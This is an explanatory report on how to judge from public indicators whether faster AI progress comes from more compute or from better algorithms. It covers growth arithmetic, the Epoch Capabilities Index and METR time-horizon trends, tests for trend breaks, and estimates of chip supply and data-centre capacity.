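# How to tell compute-driven from algorithm-driven AI acceleration using public indicators

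## Two explanations for faster AI progress and what each predicts

AI improves mainly because developers train new models with more computing power ("compute") and find better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute. Either may cause progress to speed up. AI systems now also do some of the research that leads to better algorithms, so AI may be speeding up its own development.

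These cases are hard to tell apart from outside. Companies publish their models' test results, but they seldom disclose how much compute they used, and they disclose their methods even less often. In autumn 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining the AI company Anthropic with access to internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.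 Anyone else checking the conclusion has to use public indicators and know beforehand what each explanation predicts.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Nearly all are large language models, which take in and produce text, and developers train them in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word fragment throughout a very large body of text, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest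 assistants.

Pretraining loss tracks progress in pretraining by measuring how badly the model predicts text held back from training, so lower is better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that this number does not depend on the RL stage at all. An advance in RL can therefore produce a much better model without changing the loss. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes this difference largely to RL.

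Before the final training run, researchers try an idea on a small model and, if it helps, repeat the test at larger sizes before they risk an expensive run on it. These experiments use a lot of compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research and similar work.

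Training compute is the number of operations in the run or runs that produce a model, including RL. Research compute is what a lab uses for experiments, excluding the final run and serving customers. Both are measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. In practice, the boundary between the two has become less clear. When lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, and was a fair proxy for a model's capability. Developers now also put significant compute into RL, artificial data and training one model on another's output, and regulatory counts often omit this compute.

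### Efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a unit of training compute produces. It rises with better methods and better data, and its growth over time is called algorithmic progress. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) measures a single improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the training compute of an older model divided by that of a more efficient model that performs equally well. Its clearest example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. The best earlier English-to-French translation system took 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train. The basic transformer matched or beat it with 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, a gain of more than 20 times.

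Effective compute combines the two sources of progress in one figure:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

The effective compute of a model trained with today's methods is the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the old methods. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Redwood Research guessed that training compute was growing about 3.5-fold a year and efficiency about 4.5-fold, which would mean effective compute was growing roughly 16-fold a year.

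The formula treats efficiency as a plain multiplier, which is only approximately right. Sanderson and colleagues separate improvements that help at every scale from those that help mainly in large models. In their own small training experiments, the second kind made performance worse and caught up with the baseline only as the models grew. More compute can therefore make a known method useful, and an outside observer would record algorithmic progress when the lab had only bought more chips. Data is also hard to classify. Writing better code for filtering web pages resembles algorithmic research. But when a lab pays thousands of people to build practice tasks for RL, the gain depends on money much as gains from compute do, as Redwood Research points out, and it does not multiply training compute in any simple sense. Both count towards efficiency under the definition used here.

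### The growth identity

Since effective compute is a product, its yearly growth factor is the product of the other two growth factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(growth of effective compute) = log(growth of training compute) + log(growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Suppose, for illustration, that training compute grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 6-fold. Effective compute then grows 4 × 6 = 24-fold a year. Estimates of efficiency growth vary a good deal with the method, though *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many tests on one scale, reported figures higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

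If AI progress doubled in pace, two years of growth in effective compute would have to happen in one, so effective compute would have to grow 24 × 24 = 576-fold a year. This relies on the usual assumption that each equal multiplication of effective compute produces the same gain in capability. From the identity, we can calculate how fast compute or algorithmic efficiency would have to grow to produce the speedup on its own.

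If training compute keeps growing 4-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 576 ÷ 4 = 144-fold, which on a log scale is about 2.8 times its old rate (log 144 ÷ log 6). If efficiency keeps growing 6-fold a year, training compute has to grow 576 ÷ 6 = 96-fold, about 3.3 times its old rate. After two years, the largest training runs would then be 9,216 times their starting size, compared with 16 times on the old trend.

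If algorithms normally supply a share *s* of the growth (in logarithms), then doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone requires algorithmic progress to run 1 + 1/*s* times as fast. In the example *s* is 56%, so the factor is about 2.8. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that a software-driven doubling at Anthropic would require a similar factor, 2.5 to 3. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) puts the share of algorithms higher, at perhaps 60% or 80%, which lowers the required factor to between 2.3 and 2.7.

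For smaller accelerations, the arithmetic is much less conclusive. For progress to be 30% faster than before, effective compute must grow about 62-fold a year. If efficiency growth is unchanged, training compute would have to grow about 10-fold. A lab could manage that for one year by moving chips it already owns from experiments to the final training run, but it could not do so twice. On the 2024 figures, OpenAI could in principle have moved nine-tenths of its research and development compute this way. A large acceleration that lasts is therefore much easier to attribute to compute or algorithms than a modest one that has lasted six months.

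### Four causes behind the two explanations

"More compute" and "better algorithms" are too coarse as categories, because algorithms can improve faster for several reasons, each with different implications for future progress. It helps to distinguish four causes.

In the simplest form of compute-driven progress, a lab gets a better model by training it on more chips or for longer. This used to be the default expectation. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which did not follow the pattern.

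A second possibility is that the lab finds better algorithms because it has more research compute. A lab with three times the chips for experiments can test more ideas, or test them at closer to the scale of the final training run. Compute then drives the acceleration through better algorithms. Because the final run need not grow, counting the FLOP used to train released models would miss this effect.

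The third cause is AI labour, the research and engineering work that AI systems do inside a lab. AI agents write the code for experiments, run the experiments, read the results and increasingly propose what to try next. This lets the lab do more research without hiring more people.

The fourth is a new training method, found by people, that gives a one-off gain. The obvious precedent is the use of RL to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier use of RL arrived. AI labour can hardly have caused much of that, since as late as April 2026 *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that AI tools were speeding up overall progress by only 15–20%.

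But a one-off method may not produce a single jump. Once a new stage of training exists, a lab can increase the compute behind it very quickly from a small base. OpenAI reported using ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for its predecessor o1, according to Redwood Research. Progress can then run above trend for a year or two, until the new stage is using all the available chips. During that time, the curve looks the same as it would if the pace had changed for good.

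### Why three of the causes look alike

More research compute, AI labour and a new method found by people all have the same visible result, a model that does more with each unit of training compute. Outside analysts estimate efficiency by taking the improvement in capability, subtracting what the growth in training compute should have produced, and crediting the residual to algorithms. The residual doesn't show whether people or AI had the idea, or how many experiments it took. Labs could tell these causes apart, but they treat their methods as trade secrets.

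Research compute and AI labour are especially hard to separate because they tend to grow together. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive with AI has a strong incentive to buy them proportionally more compute for experiments. After accounting for this, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, while METR attributes 80%. Both accept the same speed-up, and much of their disagreement is about how to credit the extra chips, which might never have been worth buying without the AI. AI agents and experiments also run on the same kinds of chips, so outsiders can't separate the two using a lab's total compute spending. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measures of how much of the research AI performs and how labs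 allocate their compute, the two figures outsiders most lack.

The line between AI labour and human invention is also unstable. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. A method discovered this way would belong partly to the third cause and partly to the fourth.

The two explanations still differ in what they predict, mainly about how long the acceleration lasts and what the lab spends to sustain it. The table shows what each cause predicts if it acts alone. "On trend" means growing at the same rate as before the acceleration.

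| Indicator | Larger training runs | More research compute | AI labour | One-off new method found by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Grows faster, unless labs move chips from other uses | Grows faster, unless labs move chips from other uses | Can stay on trend, though AI agents need chips as well | Can stay on trend |
| Size of training runs | Grows faster | On trend | On trend | On trend in total; the share going to the new stage rises |
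| Algorithmic efficiency | On trend | Grows faster while research compute does | Grows faster, and may keep gaining speed | Rises steeply for a time, then returns to the old rate |
| Pretraining loss | Falls faster if the extra compute goes to pretraining | Falls faster if the better methods concern pretraining | Falls faster if the better methods concern pretraining | Unchanged if the method belongs to RL; a limited extra drop if it belongs to pretraining |
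| Hiring and research spending | Spending on final runs rises; hiring and research spending on trend | Research spending rises faster than staff | Research output rises faster than staff; spending on AI agents rises | Both on trend |

Several of these predictions are weaker than they look. Chip supply is a worldwide total, and Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so one lab can make its training runs several times larger without visibly changing chip sales. Spending figures are available for individual labs but combine all of a lab's activities. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing 3-fold a year, but the money could be paying for final training runs, experiments, AI agents or customers' queries.

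Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A change this large is evidence against RL being the only cause of faster progress, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI pretrained with much more compute or much better methods. Informed guesses about individual models can be ambiguous in the same way. In April 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* predicted that the next generation of models at Anthropic and OpenAI would owe much of its gains to "scaling up and/or improving pretraining", which covers both the compute and the algorithmic explanations.

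### What depends on the answer

Governments can count chips, license their export and require developers to report training runs above a given size. Barnett (2025) calls control of computing resources a central lever in governing AI and describes algorithmic progress as the other route to greater capability. Regulators already have the right tools if larger training runs are driving an acceleration. If better algorithms are driving it, a fixed FLOP threshold covers fewer models of a given capability each year, because developers can train them with less compute. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware may slow progress but cannot prevent all of it.

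Even then, chips would still matter, since experiments and AI agents both need them. A regulator would have to look at how labs use their chips, not only at the size of the final training run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose audited disclosures of how companies use their compute and a cap on the share that goes to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI self-improvement by a year.

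The four causes imply different curves. Acceleration from larger training runs ends when funding or chip production can no longer keep up, and acceleration from a single new method fades by itself. Acceleration from AI labour might reinforce itself, as better models do more research and that research yields better models. Researchers disagree about how far this can go. Cotra thinks it could compound very rapidly, but she also notes that good ideas get harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute. That assumption rules out runaway acceleration through software alone, and it implies that a slowdown in compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

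In the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029, and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8%. Anthropic's safety policy now sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration that depends on the cause as well as the pace. As Cotra summarises it, progress must reach, or be expected to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the doubling must be plausibly attributable to AI doing that research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

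## Checking that progress has sped up

An observer must establish that progress has sped up before applying a threshold like Anthropic's or looking for the cause. One impressive model is not enough, because a release can land above the trend by luck and the next can fall back to it. The observer needs several years of results on a single scale and a test of whether the trend has become steeper. Two public series go back far enough. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR's time horizons express capability as the length of task that a model can complete.

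### How a capability index combines benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. Each one is informative for only a few years, since the models of one period score close to zero on it and those of a later period score close to 100%. Epoch AI joins these short series together with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, related by

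expected score = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 when a model's ability matches the benchmark's difficulty. The slope *a* is larger for benchmarks that separate weak models from strong ones more sharply.

Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one, while model B scores 90% and 50%. If the benchmarks have the same slope, the gap in ability between the models equals the gap in difficulty between the benchmarks. A third model tested only on the hard benchmark, with a score of 90%, is then the same distance above B as B is above A. Real scores never fit this neatly, so Epoch AI chooses the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. The unit is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150.

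Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can call AI progress faster or slower without a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warmth. He thinks no measure of AI capability has this property. Equal steps on the ECI mean equal changes in the odds of success on a given benchmark, but they are a poor guide to how useful a model has become. The objection has no complete answer, but it is weaker if trends on scales that work on different principles change slope at about the same time. METR's time horizons are the main scale to compare with the ECI.

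### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI models, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and all can be scored automatically. METR times skilled professionals and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of a task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the current suite, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

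Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log<sub>2</sub>(t)

In this formula, *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes, α rises with the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. At that point the left-hand side is zero, so log<sub>2</sub>(t) = α ÷ β.

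The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work unattended. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. The horizon is also not a sharp boundary between tasks a model can and can't do. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

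Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, from two or three seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Analysts therefore plot them on a logarithmic scale, where a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. Progress has sped up if the doubling time has shortened. Gaining more hours each year is not enough, because that happens even when the doubling time is constant.

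The trend in time horizons matters more than any single estimate for checking whether progress has sped up, and it is also much more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the series with the uncertainty in the human timings included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. If METR recruited stronger professionals for the harder tasks, it would have understated the length of those tasks in particular, and the doubling time could change. This possible bias remains untested.

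Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. When they estimated the relation from the data, tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less extra ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. But their direct estimates of each model's ability, after rescaling, almost matched METR's published horizons. METR's series may therefore still be a good guide to changes of pace, even if the literal number of minutes is unreliable.

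### Fitting and testing a trend break

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, using only the 17 that set a new record. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 dates for the breakpoint and keeping the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, which is 1.85 times as fast, or about 90% faster in Epoch AI's rounding. The same method applied to time horizons put a break in October 2024, after which they grew about 40% faster. A 40% faster trend would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

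A broken line always fits at least as well as a single straight one, so the improvement has to be large enough to justify the extra complexity. Epoch AI compared the two fits using the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which reward a close fit and penalise additional parameters. Lower scores are better, and the broken line scored 43.6 against 48.8 on the first criterion and 47.0 against 50.4 on the second. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting points. The broken line scored better on the first criterion in 90% of them and on the second in about 80%.

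This is good evidence of an acceleration, but its size and date are uncertain. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes is 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. The study also did not compare the broken line with a smooth curve that steepens continuously.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made that comparison by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures: the ECI, time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. Each curve was fitted only to earlier data and scored on how well it predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. On the first three measures, curves with an acceleration did clearly better than a single straight line. The result held when the analysts interpolated between releases, which prevents more frequent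 releases from looking like faster progress.

Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. (This ratio is larger than the earlier study's 1.85 because it compares two kinds of model rather than two periods.) Epoch AI therefore attributes the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, though it notes that developers also began using more RL and more compute per answer within the same few months.

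Several continuously steepening curves predicted almost as well, so the data do not show whether the pace of progress rose once or is still rising. A single new method might cause a one-time rise, while a continuing rise might occur if AI were speeding up AI research.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent RL training at such conditions. The series also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected. Still, the three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers automatically and RL works best. An acceleration in those fields from some time in 2024 is established, but it is not known whether other work sped up as much.

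### How long a doubling takes to show

The 2024 break is visible partly because more than a year of data has followed it. Detecting a new acceleration also requires waiting for later data, and a simplified example shows roughly how long.

Suppose the record score on a capability index has been rising by 15 points a year, close to the ECI's recent slope, and the pace then doubles to 30. A new record-setting model appears every two months, beginning on the date of the change. Each score differs from the true trend by independent random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The observer knows the old slope, the size of the noise and the date of the change. They fit a new line through the scores from that date onward and test whether its slope differs from 15 at the 5% level (two-sided).

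The uncertainty in the new slope depends on how far the release dates spread out:

standard error = noise ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their average)

Five releases fall at months 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their average is month 4, and the squared distances from it add up to 16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16 = 40 square months, or 0.278 square years. The standard error is 3 ÷ √0.278 = 5.7 points a year. The expected excess of 15 points a year is 2.6 standard errors, above the 1.96 required for significance at the 5% level.

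| Releases since the change | Months covered | Standard error of the new slope (points a year) | Expected excess ÷ standard error | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 12.7 | 1.2 | 22% |
| 4 | 6 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 46% |
| 5 | 8 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 75% |
| 6 | 10 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 94% |

Detecting a doubling therefore takes about five releases, or eight months, and even then one doubling in four would be missed. More frequent releases shorten the wait only a little, because precision depends mostly on how much time the releases span. The 17 records in Epoch AI's four-year series came about three months apart. At that rate, four releases would be enough, but they would take nine months.

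A smaller acceleration takes far longer to detect. A 30% rise in pace adds only 4.5 points a year, and the expected result becomes statistically significant only with the tenth release, after 18 months. An acceleration that a lab could produce by shifting chips to its final training run might end before outsiders could confirm it.

Most of the assumptions favor early detection, so eight months is closer to a minimum than to a typical delay. Uncertainty about the old slope hardly matters if it is as small as Epoch AI's estimate suggests, but an observer who has to estimate the noise from the same five points needs a sixth. An observer who picks the date of the change after looking at the data needs even stronger evidence, since some stretch of a noisy series will always look steep. The errors are probably not independent, because successive models from one lab tend to share strengths and a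 flawed benchmark affects the scores of many models at once. Only the assumption that the observer ignores the height of the old line may be too strict. Someone who trusts both its height and its slope could detect the doubling in about six months.

### METR's update of November 2026

The example also assumes that the noise stays the same as models improve. On METR's original tasks it has grown considerably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, which is over a year of progress even at one doubling every four months. The suite contains few very long tasks, and METR has more often had to guess how long those take people. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview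 in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new evidence on public models and the skills that matter for AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They conclude that these skills are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, which is a steady pace on the logarithmic scale and so doesn't by itself indicate another break in the trend.

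Progress on longer tasks is hard to measure because someone has to establish how long the tasks take. Timing several professionals on a task of a few hours is affordable, but doing the same for a task of several weeks is slow and very expensive, and estimates are a weak substitute. Open-ended tasks add the problem of judging the result. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were borderline above METR's bar on evaluation design, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it, but a few expert grades are not enough to estimate a rate of progress. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

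Some critics think that this gap undermines the time-horizon chart altogether. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons predicted from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job one can give a model. It has less bearing on acceleration, because a measure that is always 33 times too high can still change slope at the right time. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply, which is more relevant to acceleration. Four months is a short period for measuring a slope, but if the difference in growth persists, it will suggest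 that the speed-up on benchmarks is much weaker in real research.

### What can hide or imitate an acceleration

Saturation, where models approach a benchmark's top score, usually hides an acceleration. On the logistic curve, the same gain in ability that raises a score from 50% to 67% raises a score of 98% only to 99%. At that level, one faulty question in a hundred can hide a real improvement. Adding harder benchmarks restores the resolution but also changes what the index measures. When METR (2026) moved to its present suite in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old series. Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals, which is some evidence that the two parts of the curve are comparable.

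Training aimed at benchmarks has the opposite effect. A developer that builds practice tasks resembling a popular test will raise its models' scores faster than their general ability, and if several developers begin at once, the whole index rises faster. The best check is a test that nobody trains for, so the flat result on WeirdML V2 deserves more weight than a single benchmark normally would. Keeping tasks private also helps. METR, for example, requires companies that host models for its evaluations to retain no data from its private tasks.

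Looking at one lab alone can also cause a false alarm. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's models rose from 130.4 for Grok-2 in December 2024 to 147.4 for Grok 4 in July 2025, a rate of almost 30 points a year and about twice that of the overall record. Yet Grok 4 set no record, since OpenAI's o3-pro had scored 148.7 a month earlier. xAI was catching up, and a lab can do that by adopting methods that others have already found. Tracking the record across all labs avoids this mistake but can cause a different one. If a lab that has always improved faster than the leader finally overtakes it, the record starts to rise faster, although neither lab has changed its pace. An observer should therefore check whether a break also appears within individual labs, even though each has far fewer releases.

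Finally, public series contain only models that outsiders can test. If labs hold back their best models for longer than before, public progress looks slower than it is, and a later burst of delayed releases looks like an acceleration. Coverage is patchy even for released models. In its May 2026 update, METR had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The claimed doubling of pace at Anthropic is also hard to check from outside because METR's assessment contains redactions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's interval for it as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This claim is separate from the 2024 break and has much less public data behind it.

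### Lead time and reliability

Capability trends reveal an acceleration late. A doubling of pace becomes visible about eight months after it reaches released models, and a 30% increase after about a year and a half. The time between training a model and releasing it adds to these delays, as do the one to two weeks or more that METR needs for each evaluation. The trends are reasonably reliable for detecting a large acceleration that has lasted a year and appears on several measures, at least in programming and mathematics. They are unreliable for detecting any change that began in the past six months, and there is hardly any trend for work that no program can score.

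A speedup alone doesn't show its cause, since larger training runs and better algorithms can accelerate progress by the same amount. Telling them apart requires measuring what went into the models, and the most visible input is the supply of chips.

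## Measuring the supply of chips and data centres

Labs keep their training runs secret, but the hardware is much harder to hide. Chip makers report revenue every quarter, cloud companies report capital spending, and the largest data centres can draw more electricity than San Diego does on average. Analysts use this information to estimate how much computing power exists, how fast it is growing and, less reliably, who has it. Most of the estimates below come from Epoch AI.

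### Counting chips

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, publishes its revenue from AI hardware but seldom the number of chips sold. Epoch AI estimates the number by splitting each quarter's revenue among chip generations, using the company's comments to investors, and dividing each part by an estimated price per chip. Nvidia's chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. Errors of that size hardly affect a growth rate if they stay the same from year to year.

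The evidence on other chip makers is weaker. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and models what each chip costs to make. For Amazon's Trainium chips it relies mainly on a company disclosure, and for Huawei's chips mainly on analysts' estimates. In its sales database, Epoch AI advises against taking the error ranges for Huawei too literally.

A new chip can do several times the work of an old one, so analysts count chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, which performs about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Chip counts alone can understate growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled.

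*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that, measured this way, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. It has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI considers the signs of a further slowdown statistically insignificant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recognised any sales of its next chip, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter.

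These figures cover only new chips, while labs train on all the chips they have. The total stock responds slowly to changes in sales. It roughly tripled in 2025, and by an older Epoch AI estimate, which includes the surge of 2023, it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth rates are comparable only if they all refer to sales or all refer to the total stock.

Arithmetic speed is also a poor guide to how many AI agents the chips can run. A model produces text one fragment at a time and has to fetch its internal numbers from memory for each step, so memory and the links between chips often matter more. Epoch AI built an index that takes these into account. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold on this index, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit operations. AI labour could therefore expand quickly inside labs while the ordinary chip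 count stayed on trend. However, labs also need this capacity to serve customers, so not all of it goes to research.

### Packaging, memory and capital spending

Some constraints on chip supply are visible before the chips are made. Manufacturers join processor dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that packaging and memory, not the dies, were the bottlenecks in 2025. When they are, the capacity of a few packaging and memory plants limits chip sales, however much buyers will pay. The bottleneck can move, and *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, suggests that memory and processor dies may become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028.

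Capital spending gives an independent check on the chip count. The largest cloud companies have been raising theirs by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that this growth in spending suggests a two- to threefold yearly increase in computing capacity. That agrees with the estimate from chip sales.

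Spending is a rough measure of compute. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought nearly six times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on H100s, so a change in the mix of chips can alter supply even if budgets stay the same. The hourly price of renting a chip also rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and a lab's bill could grow that much without the lab using any more chips. The cloud companies also can't keep raising their spending indefinitely from their own income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that their combined capital spending is on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

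### Estimating data centres from satellite images and permits

Chip sales don't show where the chips go. To find out, Epoch AI examines satellite images, building permits and company statements for individual sites. If it knows the number and type of chips at a site, it estimates the site's power use by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. Otherwise it infers the power from the visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable. It expects the estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value for about 80% of sites.

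Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, ranks the site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. Colossus 2, the Tennessee site of xAI (now part of SpaceX), is second with about 946 megawatts. The estimate for Colossus 2 could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, giving a range of about 680 to 1,320 megawatts, so the order of the two sites is uncertain.

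More power does not always mean more computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2 probably has about 1.2 million. The Colossus 2 figure is derived from two other estimates. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* gives Horinger 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had earlier forecast 1.4 million for Colossus 2 in 2026, which by this estimate is about a fifth too high but well within the usual error.

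The biggest sites are growing faster than chip supply as a whole. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a doubling time of nine months for earlier leading systems. The two studies define a system differently, so the comparison is only weak evidence that growth at the largest sites has sped up. Still, the computing capacity available for one very large training run can grow faster than world chip sales.

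### From chip order to released model

Data centre projects give the earliest sign of future computing supply. Epoch AI lists a planned data centre only after construction has started, and its November 2026 ranking includes a site due for completion in the second quarter of 2028, about a year and a half later. SemiAnalysis also tracks leases, and counted just under $1 trillion of binding leases signed in 2026 by October.

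Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that the world will add more than 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, about as much as existed in 2024. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data. At least one investor expects only half as much new capacity, but that looks more like a minimum, because the analysts had already identified more than 24 gigawatts at an advanced stage of construction on just 40 campuses.

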